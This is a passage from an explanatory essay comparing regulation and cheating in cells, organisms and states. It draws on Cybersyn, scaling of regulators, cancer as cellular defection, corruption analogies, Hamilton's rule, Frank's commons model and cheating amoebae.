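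| System 3 | Allocates resources and supervises current work | Industry managers |
| System 4 | Studies the outside world and plans ahead | A planning office |
| System 5 | Settles the organisation's purpose and policy | The board or minister |

Each factory contains the same five functions on a smaller scale. It runs its own affairs, and higher levels step in only when it fails to correct a problem or when its actions harm the rest.

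Beer had a chance to apply the model to a national economy in 1971, when Fernando Flores, an official in Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile, asked him to help manage the industries that the state was taking over. Their project, Cybersyn, was to send daily figures for output, absenteeism and the like to a computer in Santiago by telex, a network of linked teleprinters. Software would look for unusual changes and alert the factory concerned. The alert would go to a higher level only if the factory did not solve the problem within a set time.

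In October 1972, truck owners went on strike, and shopkeepers and others joined them. Officials used the telex network to find out where supplies were short and which roads were open, and to direct the trucks still running. This is reasonable evidence that rapid messages help a government in an emergency, but how much they helped in this case is unclear, since the strike ended only after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet.

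The strike also did not test the automatic part of the design, because people exchanged messages and decided what to do, as they might have done by telephone. The team built a prototype control room, but it never came into regular use, and the software never regulated the economy. The military coup of 11 September 1973 ended the project, so Cybersyn does not show whether Beer's model would have worked as a way to run a national industry.

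### How many regulators a system needs

Deutsch and Beer described what regulation does but not how much of it a growing system needs. In *How much regulation do we need from genomes to society?*, Yang, Kempes and colleagues (2024) compare how much regulation there is in bacteria, companies, universities, government agencies and cities. They define regulators as parts whose main task is to adjust or coordinate other parts. In a cell, these are genes that switch other genes on and off, and in a company, they are managers. For cities, the researchers count lawyers.

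Their model starts from harmful interactions, such as two proteins interfering with each other or two employees duplicating each other's work. A system can tolerate the clash, assign a regulator to deal with it, or separate the two parties into different compartments, such as departments, but each option has drawbacks.

Suppose that f workers all deal with one another. Each worker can pair with f − 1 others, so there are f(f − 1)/2 pairs. If a fraction μ of the pairs clash, the number of clashes is μf(f − 1)/2. Yang and colleagues write ρ for μ/2, which shortens this to ρf(f − 1). If one regulator can handle θ clashes, and handling them costs less than putting up with them, it pays to add regulators until every clash has one:

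r = ρf(f − 1)/θ

For large f this is close to ρf²/θ, so doubling the number of workers roughly quadruples both the clashes and the regulators needed. This is the square law for a well-mixed system, in which anyone may interact with anyone else.

The square law limits size. Let each worker produce b and each regulator cost half as much, b/2. Yang and colleagues take ρ = 0.10, which means that one pair in five clashes, and let each regulator handle ten clashes. The number of regulators is then 0.01 × f(f − 1), and the surplus is the workers' output minus the regulators' cost:

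| Workers | Regulators | Surplus, in units of one worker's output |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 25 | about 38 |
| 100 | 99 | about 50 |
| 150 | about 224 | about 38 |
| 201 | 402 | 0 |

Yang and colleagues give the limit as about 200 members, not counting regulators. At that size the organisation has two regulators for every worker and no surplus. The table shows that the surplus is greatest at about 100 workers, so an organisation would have good reason to change its structure long before it reached the limit.

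Dividing the workers into compartments reduces the number of regulators needed. If workers are in teams of ten and deal only with their own team, each team has 0.10 × 10 × 9 = 9 clashes, which take up nine-tenths of one regulator's time. Two hundred workers make twenty teams and need 18 regulators instead of 398. Four hundred workers need 36. Team size is fixed, so the number of regulators now grows in proportion to the number of workers.

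Simon's watchmaker gained from stable blocks in a similar way, because an interruption damaged only one block. However, the saving depends on people in different compartments never clashing. Ministries compete for money and provinces quarrel over water, so a state will save less than the model implies.

To compare the model with data, Yang and colleagues fitted the formula r = r₀N^β, where r is the number of regulators, N is total size, r₀ is a constant and the exponent β sets how fast regulators increase with size. The model gives β = 2 for a well-mixed system and β = 1 for one with compartments. The last column of the table below follows from the exponents.

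| System | Regulators counted | Exponent β | Effect of doubling size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small bacteria | Regulatory genes | 1.65 | 3.1 times as many |
| Large bacteria | Regulatory genes | 1.37 | 2.6 times as many |
| US cities | Lawyers | 1.28 | 2.4 times as many |
| US federal agencies | Managers | 0.94 | 1.9 times as many |
| Norwegian companies | Managers | 0.91 | 1.9 times as many |
| South Korean companies | Managers | 0.72 | 1.6 times as many |

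The order matches the model's prediction. Proteins mix fairly freely inside a bacterium, city dwellers mix less freely, and agencies and companies are divided into departments. The exact values fit less well. The value for small bacteria is below 2, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the way bacteria group related genes together. The 95% confidence interval for federal agencies, 0.90 to 0.96, is below 1, so larger agencies have slightly fewer managers per employee. The basic model does not predict this decrease, and economies of scale are an explanation added afterwards.

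Yang and colleagues also judged how compartmentalised each kind of system was from general descriptions rather than measurements. A critic could say that the ranking was easy to match because nobody had fixed it independently. Counting lawyers is also a doubtful way to measure regulation, since many lawyers in large cities work for clients elsewhere. The evidence for managers is more direct, but it omits the time other employees spend on forms and rules, so it cannot settle whether large organisations are less bureaucratic.

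Two organisations of equal size may need different amounts of management if one does more varied work. Industries with a wider mix of occupations tended to have more managers than their size predicted, with a correlation of 0.59. Among federal agencies, the correlation was only 0.20.

The biological data cover genes in bacteria and in single-celled organisms with a nucleus, and the human data cover cities, companies, universities, federal agencies and Wikipedia. They don't cover whole animal bodies or nation-states, so they can't show how the number of hormone-producing cells changes with an animal's size, or how many officials a country needs as its population grows. The study supports the narrower conclusion that dividing a system into compartments can slow the growth of the resources it devotes to regulation.

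### Signals and the people who handle them

The model treats a clash between two genes and a clash between two employees alike. This does no harm when counting pairs, but it matters a great deal when a government relies on what people report. A beta cell releases insulin through a chemical process that evolution has shaped. The process can go wrong, and a doctor can inject insulin that the liver responds to as if the body had made it, but the beta cell does not alter its signal for fear of the consequences, as a person might.

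During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported enormous grain harvests because their superiors demanded success. The state took grain from the villages on the basis of those figures, and the famine that followed killed tens of millions of people. Faster communication would not have helped, because the figures were false.

People also withhold information. Soviet factory managers often concealed how much they could produce, because a good result one year led planners to set a higher target for the next. The planners knew this and raised targets to compensate, which gave managers another reason to hide capacity. Beer's system would have faced the same problem in any factory whose manager expected the figures to affect the next budget.

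Even honest people may change their behaviour once they know the rule. Cannon wanted an authority that stored surplus goods and released them in a crisis, much as the liver stores glycogen. The European Community bought surplus butter at guaranteed prices, and farmers who could count on a buyer kept producing more than consumers wanted. By the mid-1980s the Community had more than a million tonnes in storage. In the body, storing glycogen does not cause the gut to send the liver more sugar.

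Being able to interpret a rule is also useful, because no rule fits every case. A customs officer may let a perishable cargo through when one form is missing, and a clerk may notice a misprint in an instruction. Workers who want to put pressure on an employer without going on strike sometimes "work to rule", which means they slow the work down by following every instruction exactly.

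## Defection by cells and by citizens

Defectors usually break a rule, unlike employees who work to rule, who can harm a firm while following every instruction. Defection among cells can lead to cancer. Tax evasion, bribery and organised crime are forms of defection among citizens, and politicians often call them a cancer on society.

### Five ways for a cell to cheat

In *Cancer across the tree of life*, Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015) define cheating as breaking shared rules, including those encoded in genes, in a way that benefits the cheater. For a body cell, the benefit is more descendants within the same body. The term describes what the cell does and does not imply that cheating evolved as a strategy. They list five forms of cooperation that a complex body needs, and cancer cells can cheat on all of them.

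| Form of cooperation | A cooperating cell | A cheating cell |
|---|---|---|
| Restrained division | Divides only in response to the right signals | Keeps dividing |
| Controlled death | Destroys itself when it is infected, damaged or surplus | Survives |
| Division of labour | Matures into a specialised type and does that type's work | Stays immature or loses its specialised form |
| Resource sharing | Lives on its share of the common supply | Attracts extra blood vessels and takes more |
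| Upkeep of the environment | Helps to maintain the protein scaffolding between cells | Breaks the scaffolding down and moves through it |

"Cancer across the tree of life" surveys cancer and similar growths in animals, plants, fungi and algae. It reports cheating on the division of labour in every form of multicellular life, a feature that the usual lists of cancer's hallmarks had left out. The paper counts an abnormal growth as cancer only if it has broken through the membrane beneath its tissue or spread to another part of the body.

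Much of this evidence comes from the appearance of tissue. Off Plymouth, 7 of 95 brittle stars (relatives of the starfish) had dark growths near the base of an arm. Because the cells had multiplied rapidly, looked embryonic and had spread through the skin, Aktipis and colleagues infer that they cheated on cell division, the division of labour and upkeep, respectively. Such observations can show that cells broke a rule, but they are weaker evidence that the cells gained by it, which the definition also requires.

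### How a line of cheating cells spreads

Somatic evolution, which is mutation and selection among the cells of one body during its lifetime, works in the following way:

1. The DNA of a cell changes, through a copying error or through damage such as sunlight causes. Cells in the lining of the oesophagus, the tube from throat to stomach, gain about 40 mutations a year, according to *Spatiotemporal Analysis of Molecular Continuity in Pathogenesis of Squamous Cell Carcinoma* (2026).
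2. When the cell divides, its descendants inherit the change.
3. Most changes have no effect on how a cell behaves, but a few increase the number of its descendants that go on dividing.
4. Those descendants, which together form a clone, take over space from their neighbours.
5. A cell somewhere in the clone gains another useful change, and a new clone grows inside the old one.

A mutant cell line can grow large with only a small advantage. When a cell in the lining of the oesophagus divides, on average one daughter goes on dividing, while the other matures and eventually falls off the surface. If a mutation raises the average number of dividing daughters to 1.04, the expected number of dividing cells descended from one mutant is about 50 after 100 rounds of division (1.04¹⁰⁰) and about 2,500 after 200. Many such lines still die out early, because both daughters of the first mutant cell may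 mature by chance.

As the clone grows, further mutations also become more likely. If a dividing cell has a one-in-a-million chance each year of gaining a particular second mutation, a clone of 2,500 such cells has a chance of about one in 400. A cancer usually needs several mutations in the same cell, so a larger early clone is more likely to lead to one.

### Mutant clones in healthy tissue

Healthy people have many of these clones. Martincorena's *Somatic mutation and clonal expansions in human tissues* (2019) describes a study of normal skin from four people aged 55 to 73. The average cell in sun-exposed skin carried more than 10,000 mutations, and about one cell in four had a cancer-gene mutation that had helped its clone grow.

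Sunlight might have made skin a special case, so Martincorena, Fowler and colleagues examined 844 small samples of normal oesophagus from nine organ donors aged 20 to 75 (*Somatic mutant clones colonize the human esophagus with age*, 2018). The oesophageal cells had about a tenth as many mutations overall as skin cells of a similar age but, contrary to the researchers' expectations, more mutations in cancer genes. Clones with such mutations covered much of the lining in middle-aged and older donors.

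To find out whether the clones had spread by selection or by luck, the researchers compared mutations that alter the protein a gene encodes with mutations that leave the protein the same and so give the cell no advantage. If no mutation helped a cell, both kinds would appear in detectable clones at the rates chance predicts. Across 74 cancer genes, mutations that cut a protein short were 8.6 times as common as chance predicted. Chance therefore accounts for 1 in every 8.6 of these mutations, and selection for the other 7.6, or 88%.

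In *Somatic mutation and selection at population scale*, Lawson, Abascal and colleagues (2025) extended the work to cheek swabs from 1,042 people. In older people, 10–20% of cheek cells carried mutations that help clones grow, and the researchers found such mutations in 46 genes. The clones were mostly tiny, and most did not keep growing, according to the Wellcome Sanger Institute's *Improved genetic tool reveals hidden mutations that can drive cancer*. Cells that break the rule on division are therefore common in healthy people, and few of their clones become tumours.

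### Deviant cells that hold tumours back

Two of the genes involved, NOTCH1 and TP53, show how differently such clones can affect the body. NOTCH1 encodes a receptor that helps cells mature, and TP53 encodes a protein that can stop a damaged cell from dividing.

| Gene and tissue | Healthy cells with a mutation | Cancers with a mutation |
|---|---|---|
| NOTCH1, oesophagus (middle-aged and older donors) | 12–80% | About 10% |
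| TP53, oesophagus (middle-aged and older donors) | 2–37% | Over 90% |
| NOTCH1, mouth (ages 65–85) | About 10% | 16% |
| TP53, mouth (ages 65–85) | About 3% | 69% |

The figures for cancers refer to squamous cancers of the oesophagus and of the head and neck. In an oesophagus where 40% of the cells carry a NOTCH1 mutation, about 40% of cancers would carry it too if the mutation had no effect on cancer risk. The actual figure is 10%, so the 40% of cells with the mutation produce 10 of every 100 cancers and the other 60% produce 90. A cell with the mutation is therefore about a sixth as likely to become cancerous as a cell without it. This estimate is rough because the cancers and the healthy samples came from different people, but it suggests that the mutation helps a clone spread while making cancer less likely.

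Experiments in mice support this interpretation. *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium* (2023) reports that cells with a mutated copy of *Notch1* outcompeted normal cells in the lining of the oesophagus, yet deleting the gene slowed the growth of tumours. The structure of the lining hardly changed when the mutant cells took it over.

Mutant clones can also remove tumours that have already formed. Colom, Herms and colleagues (2021), in *Mutant clones in normal epithelium outcompete and eliminate emerging tumours*, followed microscopic tumours in the oesophagus of mice and found that most soon disappeared. Mutant clones in the surrounding tissue had pushed them out. The tumour cells showed no sign of dying, dividing more slowly or being attacked by the immune system. More tumours vanished when the researchers added highly competitive clones, and fewer did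 when they used a drug to suppress the competition, which is good evidence that competition caused the losses. The tumours contained up to about 100 cells, according to the Wellcome Sanger Institute's *Mutated cells drive out early tumours from the oesophagus* (2021), which also notes that researchers still have to look for the same effect in human tissue.

Competition from other clones also restrains dangerous ones. In *p53 mutation in normal esophagus promotes multiple stages of carcinogenesis* (2022), clones with a mutation in the mouse version of TP53 spread through most of an otherwise normal oesophagus within a year. In mice whose oesophagus was already full of other mutant clones, they reached only 5.5% of its area.

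Even among cells, therefore, deviance is not the same as harm. A NOTCH1 clone breaks the rule on division and takes its neighbours' space, but it may make the body safer. This benefit is accidental, because selection favours whatever helps the clone spread, whether or not it helps the animal. Similarly, a smuggler who drives a more violent gang out of a port might protect the public without intending to.

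### Cooperation among tumour cells

Cells that cheat the body may still cooperate with each other. Cell lines that each have only some of the abilities a tumour needs might survive side by side by using substances that the others release. One line might make a growth factor, for example, while another attracts blood vessels. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, known for his computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, proposed this in 2006 with David Axelrod and Kenneth Pienta. Cancer researchers had generally assumed that a single line must acquire every ability.

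Capp, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells*, call this the most common explanation of cooperation in tumours. It is known as by-product mutualism, in which each party benefits from something the other does for its own benefit. Suppose a cell loses 1 by making a growth factor, gains 3 from the part it absorbs, and gives its neighbour 2. Its net gain from producing is 2, whatever the neighbour does, so it would be worse off if it stopped. If most of the factor drifts away and the producer gains only 0.5 from its own output, it has a net loss of 0.5 from producing, and the cells are again in a prisoner's dilemma.

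Some experiments fit Axelrod's idea. Capp and colleagues describe a breast cancer in which one line of cells could not grow without a signalling protein that another line released. In a mouse model of lung cancer, two types of cell spread to other organs only when they were together. Capp and colleagues define cooperation strictly, as behaviour that evolved at least partly because it benefits others. Cells that merely live on each other's waste do not meet that standard, so the experiments show mutual benefit more clearly than cooperation.

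Other experiments show the prisoner's dilemma among cancer cells. In *Collapse of Intra-Tumor Cooperation Induced by Engineered Defector Cells*, Archetti (2021) removed the gene for an essential growth factor from some cancer cells and mixed them with cells that still made it. The non-producers spread, and the whole population then grew more slowly. Archetti suggests that doctors might one day treat tumours with the non-producers, though these tests took place in laboratory dishes.

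Whether a cell is a defector thus depends on which group is considered. Archetti's engineered cells cheat other cancer cells, which might benefit the patient. Similarly, criminals who testify against their associates defect from their group but may benefit the wider society. Tommaso Buscetta, a member of the Sicilian Mafia, broke its code of silence in 1984, and his evidence helped prosecutors convict more than 300 people in Palermo in 1987.

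### From tax evasion to secession

Tax evasion is the closest political match to the definition of defection, as in the flood wall example. How much people evade depends heavily on opportunity. The US Internal Revenue Service estimated that in 2014–2016 taxpayers failed to report about 1% of wages, which employers report and withhold tax from, but about 55% of income that nobody else reports. A difference in honesty between employees and the self-employed is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

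Corruption, unlike evasion, requires a position of trust. An inspector who sells building permits uses a power the state granted. The permits are worth a bribe only as long as the state punishes people who build without them, so the inspector has an interest in seeing the rule enforced even while breaking it. A tumour also depends on the body it damages, but its cells cannot act on that fact.

Members of a criminal organisation defect together. The Sicilian Mafia has long collected money from shopkeepers, settled disputes and punished those who disobeyed it, competing with the state's claim to a monopoly on legitimate force. It resembles a tumour whose cells support one another. But Capp and colleagues point out that cooperation among cancer cells has to start afresh in each patient, because the cells nearly always die with their host. A criminal organisation can recruit new members and teach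 them its code, so it can outlive its founders.

The leaders of a coup try to take over the state instead of living off it. In April 1961, four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from negotiating Algerian independence. De Gaulle broadcast an order not to obey them. Conscripts heard it on transistor radios, many refused to help the generals, and the coup collapsed within days. A tumour can disrupt the whole body with its hormones, but it does not replace the brain. Slave-making ants are a closer parallel to a coup. A queen enters a colony of another species, kills its queen and lays eggs, which the workers raise. But she comes from outside the colony, so her takeover looks more like a foreign conquest.

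Secession need not be defection, since a region that leaves a state can give up the benefits of membership along with the duties. In 2006, 55.5% of voters in Montenegro chose to leave its union with Serbia, just over the agreed threshold of 55%, and Serbia accepted the result. A seceding region defects if it keeps the benefits without the duties, for example by leaving its share of the common debt to everyone else. Cancer cells that spread to another organ have not seceded, because they still live on the same blood supply. The few cancers that pass from one animal to another, such as the facial tumours that Tasmanian devils spread by biting, leave the original body but then live off another.

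### Cancer as corruption

In 1996 James Wolfensohn, then president of the World Bank, called corruption a cancer. Bukkuri and Adler (2021), in *Viewing Cancer Through the Lens of Corruption*, reverse the comparison, hoping to find new cancer treatments. Economists often define corruption as the abuse of public office for private gain. Cells hold no office, so Bukkuri and Adler widen the definition to any violation of public trust and apply it to the signals cells use to coordinate. A cancer cell can obtain a large supply of blood with a signal that takes few resources to produce, much as a small bribe can secure a large contract.

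They explain why such signals are usually honest by comparing cells with chicks in a nest. A hungry chick gains more from a worm than a full one does, so loud begging tends to indicate real hunger. A healthy cell with enough growth factor is like the full chick, because its internal controls stop it from dividing faster if it gets more. Once a mutation disables those controls, extra growth factor gives a cell more descendants, and selection favours cells that exaggerate their need. Cells can also display false signs of quality. Some tissues eliminate cells that carry the "Lose" form of a surface protein when their neighbours carry the "Win" form, and precancerous cells can make more of the "Win" form whatever their condition.

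This account describes a mechanism that people can look for in states. Signals become unreliable when senders lose little and gain a lot by faking them. The local officials who exaggerated grain harvests in China's Great Leap Forward had strong reasons to send false signals, and so do firms that overstate their losses to obtain a subsidy. However, the widened definition groups officials who lied to protect themselves from angry superiors with those who lied to enrich themselves, although the first group were not necessarily corrupt in the ordinary sense.

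Bukkuri and Adler also compare treatment with public policy. Some drugs block one pathway that a tumour uses to grow, and the tumour often keeps growing by using another. In most patients treated with one such drug, trastuzumab, the disease advances again within a year. They liken these drugs to a tax on a product that buyers can easily replace, and ordinary chemotherapy, which attacks all rapidly dividing cells, to a tax on petrol.

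Their political examples follow a similar pattern. In Ghana, observers reduced fraud at the polling stations they visited, but fraud increased at nearby stations without observers. When Romania put cameras in school examination halls, cheating fell overall, but richer pupils could still bribe examiners individually, so the policy hurt poorer pupils more.

In both tumours and elections, pressure in one place can move a problem elsewhere, but the causes and remedies differ. Party agents in Ghana could learn in advance where the observers would be and choose another polling station, so keeping the list of stations secret might have helped. Secrecy would not help against a tumour, because its resistance to a drug does not depend on foreknowledge. Some cells happen to resist the drug, and they multiply after the others die.

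Bukkuri and Adler concede that corruption is a poor model of cancer if the word means only bribery, that taxation has no direct parallel in a decentralised body, and that their general ideas still need mathematical models.

### Cancer as a broken contract

Political philosophers such as Hobbes used the idea of a social contract to explain why people should obey a government. Salzet's *Cancer, collapse, and the politics of somatic evolution* (2026) applies this idea to the body. Cells give up their independence in exchange for food, protection and the benefits of specialisation. Checks inside each cell, the immune system and the structure of tissues enforce the contract. Cancer develops as this enforcement weakens, until "cells can defect and still prosper".

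The comparison is useful for examining the conditions that let cheats succeed, as well as the cheats themselves. Salzet uses it to explain adaptive therapy, in which doctors reduce or pause the dose when the tumour shrinks, so that cells still sensitive to the drug survive and compete with the resistant ones. Conventional treatment gives the highest dose a patient can bear, which may kill every tumour cell except the resistant ones and leave them all the space. Salzet describes the doctor as a "contract manager", but the sensitive cells have agreed to nothing. Their competition with resistant cells for room and resources fully explains how they help the patient.

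Salzet calls the framework a heuristic, or aid to thought, and not a formal model of evolution. He acknowledges that cells have no intentions, that nobody negotiates their contract, and that the body contains no conscious state. The framework therefore leaves out most of the social contract's role in political philosophy. Hobbes held that subjects owe obedience only while the sovereign can protect them, but a cell has no such duty, so it cannot be released from one when its tissue is badly inflamed. Salzet's contract consists of constraints and their enforcement, which can exist without anyone's agreement, as they do in a prison.

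The word "credible" also means different things for cells and for states. Salzet writes that the cells' contract eventually stops being credible, and compares this with international climate agreements, which can unravel without credible enforcement. Governments may abandon such an agreement because they expect others to do so, even before anyone has broken it. Cells have no such expectations, and a tumour can grow only when control actually fails.

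### Where the argument from cancer breaks

People who call corruption a cancer often mean that it will spread until someone cuts it out. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. Members of the group differ in whether they defect.
2. The successors of a defector inherit the tendency to defect.
3. Defectors gain more successors because they defect.
4. Nothing in the process looks ahead.

Cancer cells satisfy all four, with a small reservation about the second. Salzet points out that they can also switch between states without genetic change, so one cell may behave differently at different times.

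The first premise holds for citizens too, since some cheat on their taxes and others do not. The second is much weaker. Until 2002, diplomats at the United Nations could ignore parking fines in New York. The economists Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel found that diplomats from countries with more corruption left more fines unpaid, so people bring habits from home. The city then gained the power to take away offenders' diplomatic number plates, and unpaid violations fell by almost 98%. New York did not have to replace the diplomats with more honest ones, because the same people changed their behaviour once it had consequences.

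The third premise can hold for people if "successors" includes imitators, but imitation works differently from descent. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this with a model of a riot, which applies equally well to tax evasion. Suppose that, among 100 taxpayers, the first will evade whatever the others do, the second will evade after seeing one other person do it, the third after seeing two, and so on. The first person's evasion sets off the second's, which sets off the third's, and soon all 100 are evading. If the second taxpayer instead waits to see two evaders, nobody follows the first, and the other 99 go on paying. Because two almost identical populations can behave in opposite ways, a rise in evasion may be a poor guide to how dishonest people are. Evasion can also spread as quickly as news travels.

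The fourth premise is false for people because they can plan ahead, which helps both defectors and their opponents. Tax evaders hire accountants and study inspectors' methods before they act. Citizens can appoint inspectors before evasion spreads, and they can also bargain with those who refuse to cooperate, as the Roman senate did when it gave the plebs their tribunes.

### Strikes, whistleblowers and unlawful orders

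Foresight and bargaining also allow people to break a rule because they object to it. A tax evader wants everyone else to keep paying, because the tax funds public services the evader uses, whereas a dissenter wants to change the rule for everyone or hold officials to a higher one. Cells can deviate, sometimes harmlessly or even usefully, but they cannot dissent, because dissent involves giving reasons.

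Strikers stop contributing, as defectors do, but they may be seeking a benefit for other workers too. In August 1980 workers occupied the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk, although communist Poland did not allow independent trade unions. They lost pay, risked arrest and published their demands. On 31 August the government agreed to let workers form such unions. Like most strikers, the shipyard workers wanted something for themselves, but they sought it through a rule that would also apply to others. Within a strike, the defector is the worker who keeps working on full pay and later receives the pay rise that the others win.

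Whistleblowers break a rule of secrecy to pass on information. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned former classmates about patients with an illness that resembled SARS. The city's health authorities had forbidden the release of such information without permission, and the police made him sign a statement that he had spread falsehoods. In March 2020, after his death from Covid-19, an official inquiry found the reprimand improper and the police withdrew it. His warning served the purpose of the reporting system even though it broke the system's rules. An infected cell also warns the body by displaying fragments of the virus on its surface, where immune cells can detect them. But it breaks no rule by doing so, and it cannot decide to warn the body when the normal channel has failed.

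The law may require a soldier to disobey an officer's unlawful order. A US court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley in 1971 of murdering Vietnamese villagers at My Lai. Calley said that he had followed orders, but the judge told the jury that obedience was no excuse if a person of ordinary sense would have known the order was unlawful. No comparable rule lets a healthy cell reject a mistaken signal to destroy itself. A mutation that lets the cell survive will also protect it from correct signals.

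None of these signs of dissent is decisive on its own. Whistleblowers may need to hide their names, and a corrupt minister may claim in public to be the victim of political persecution. The generals who seized Algiers in 1961 acted openly, took great risks and said that they were saving France, and the conscripts who refused to help them could have said the same. A referendum three months earlier had provided independent evidence of which side the public supported. About 75% of voters had backed de Gaulle's policy of self-determination for Algeria, which the generals were trying to overturn by force.

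## Common interest: clones and fellow citizens

Most cells never start a tumour, and most citizens of a stable state obey most of its laws, but cells have a reason to cooperate that citizens largely lack. A liver cell's genes can reach the next generation only through the animal's eggs or sperm, so the cell does best by helping the animal breed and normally gains nothing by defecting.

### Hamilton's rule

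Biologists measure this common interest by relatedness, r, which is how much more genetically alike two members of a group are than two random members of the population. It is 1 for clones, 1/2 for full siblings, 1/8 for first cousins and 0 for random pairs. For a single gene variant, r depends on how common the variant is in a typical carrier's group and in the whole population. Suppose 10% of the population carry the variant, but a typical carrier lives in a group where 55% do. The difference is 45 percentage points, half the maximum possible difference of 90, so r is 0.5.

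In 1964 the British biologist William Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours an act that helps a relative at the helper's expense:

rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, and b is the number of extra offspring the relative has as a result. Suppose the helper gives up one offspring and the relative has three more. Between full siblings rb is 1.5, which is more than 1, so the tendency to help spreads. Between first cousins rb is 0.375, so the tendency dies out. Between clones r is 1, so the tendency spreads whenever b is greater than c.

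An infected body cell that destroys itself is an extreme case. It loses no offspring in the next generation, so c is zero, and its death may protect the eggs or sperm that carry its genes.

Relatedness also changes the prisoner's dilemma. Two clones that inherit the same rule of behaviour make the same move, so they either both cooperate and get 3 each or both defect and get 1 each, and neither can get the 5 that makes defection tempting.

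Clones still get cancer because new mutations bring cells back into conflict with their neighbours. A mutant cell shares nearly all its genes with the cells around it, but not the one that makes it cheat, and for that gene its relatedness to them is close to zero. *Principles of cooperation across systems* (Aktipis, 2015) argues that even groups of seemingly identical members need several layers of checks, and that bodies suppress cheating by cells just strongly enough, and for long enough, to survive until they can reproduce.

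### Frank's model of the commons

Hamilton's rule deals with one act of help at a time. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank modelled a group whose members compete for a resource they all depend on, as herders do on a common pasture. In the basic version, which Frank (1996) sets out in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary*, a member's success w is its share of the resource times the productivity of the group:

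w = (z_i/z)(1 − z)

Here z_i is how hard the member competes, and z is the group average. A member that competes harder than average gets a larger share of the resource. But competition also damages the resource, as overgrazing damages a pasture, and this lowers everyone's yield.

Suppose every member competes at 0.2 and therefore has a success of 0.8. A mutant then competes at 0.3. Its relatives in the group tend to carry the same mutation, so the group's average rises by r times the mutant's increase of 0.1. The table shows the mutant's success and the level of competition at which the population settles.

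| Relatedness r | Average in the mutant's group | Mutant's success (normal: 0.80) | Stable selfishness z* | Everyone's success at z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.201 | 1.19 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The stable level is the one at which a small change in z_i no longer pays. Multiplying out the formula gives w = z_i/z − z_i. Since z rises by r for each unit by which z_i rises, the slope is

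dw/dz_i = 1/z − r·z_i/z² − 1

At the stable level all members compete equally hard, so z_i and z both equal z*, and the slope is zero. This gives (1 − r)/z* = 1, or

z* = 1 − r

Everyone then has an equal share, so each member's success is 1 − z*, which equals r. Clones leave the resource intact. Members with a relatedness of 0.5 waste half of it, and near-strangers waste almost all of it, although each would be better off if they all held back.

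Frank counts a member as part of its own group, so in his model r cannot fall below 1/N in a group of N members. For a herder alone on a pasture, who bears all the damage, r is 1. For ten unrelated herders, r is 0.1 and z* is 0.9. For ten million taxpayers, r is practically zero, because each gets back about a ten-millionth of what their own tax buys.

The herders in this model cannot talk, make rules or stop one another, so the model describes the temptation a group of strangers faces but does not predict what they will do. Frank (2003), in *Repression of competition and the evolution of cooperation*, treats kinship and limits on competition within the group, such as policing, as the two main routes to cooperation.

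### One founding cell and an early germline

Animals keep r close to 1 by starting each body from a single cell. Suppose one in ten of the cells a parent can use to make offspring carries a mutation for cheating. If each offspring grows from one cell, a tenth of the offspring consist entirely of cheats and the others contain none. The cheats have no cooperators to exploit, so their bodies work badly or die. If each offspring grows from ten cells picked at random, 65% of the offspring start with at least one cheat, and nearly every cheat has cooperators to exploit.

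The early separation of the germline limits what a cell line can gain by cheating. In a human embryo, the cells that will give rise to eggs or sperm are recognisable by about the fourth week. After that, a mutation elsewhere in the body cannot be inherited. If any cell could become an egg, selection within the body would favour cell lines that invaded the ovaries, and the next generation would inherit their selfish traits. Early separation also leaves fewer cells in which a heritable mutation can arise.

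In *What is an organism?*, Queller and Strassmann list a one-cell start and an early germline among the features of a typical organism, but they point out that some organisms do not develop from a single cell. Biologists can use one of these, the soil amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, to find out what happens when relatedness falls.

### Cheating amoebae

This amoeba lives alone and eats bacteria until its food runs out. Starving cells then gather, about 10,000 at a time, into a slug that crawls towards heat and light. About a fifth of the cells die to build a stalk, and the rest climb it and become spores. The stalk and its spores make up a fruiting body. Since the cells come from the surrounding soil, they may belong to different clones, and a clone can cheat by supplying less than its share of the stalk, so that more of its cells become spores.

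Washington University in St. Louis' *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds* (2011) describes two experiments on this kind of cheating that Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick, Strassmann, Queller and Sara Fox published that year. In one, they grew 24 lines from a single ancestral clone and kept relatedness low. Each round, they mixed the spores of a line thoroughly and spread a million of them on a fresh plate, so a new cheating mutant would mostly have non-mutants as neighbours. After 31 rounds, or about 290 generations, they mixed each line with its ancestor in equal numbers to see which produced more of the spores.

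Walker, Sherpa and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the 24 lines in *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* and reported that 19 of them cheated their ancestor. On average, 31% of the individuals in a line could no longer form fruiting bodies on their own, and the highest share in any line was 69%. The ancestor had no such individuals.

These non-fruiting amoebae might have spread because they were better at feeding, rather than because they cheated. The gene that had mutated most often may encode a receptor that amoebae use to find bacteria. Walker and colleagues therefore ran a similar experiment in which the amoebae never reached the multicellular stage. Non-fruiting mutants hardly increased, so their advantage in the original experiment probably came from cheating.

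In the other 2011 experiment, the researchers measured how often such mutants arise. They let an amoeba multiply into a visible colony, moved one randomly chosen descendant to a new plate, and repeated this in 90 lines for almost a thousand generations. None of the lines lost the ability to form fruiting bodies. Since there were no losses in some 90,000 opportunities, the rate is very probably below about 1 in 30,000 per generation, by a common statistical rule of thumb.

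The researchers then calculated that the descendants of a single amoeba could divide for 100 generations or more before cheats endangered cooperation. About 45 doublings would produce the 36 trillion cells of a human body, and a colony could reach the size of a blue whale well within the limit. But a colony of amoebae is much simpler than a whale, and both whales and people get tumours. Starting from one cell protects later generations from inherited cheating, but each animal still needs other defences against cheating cells during its own life.

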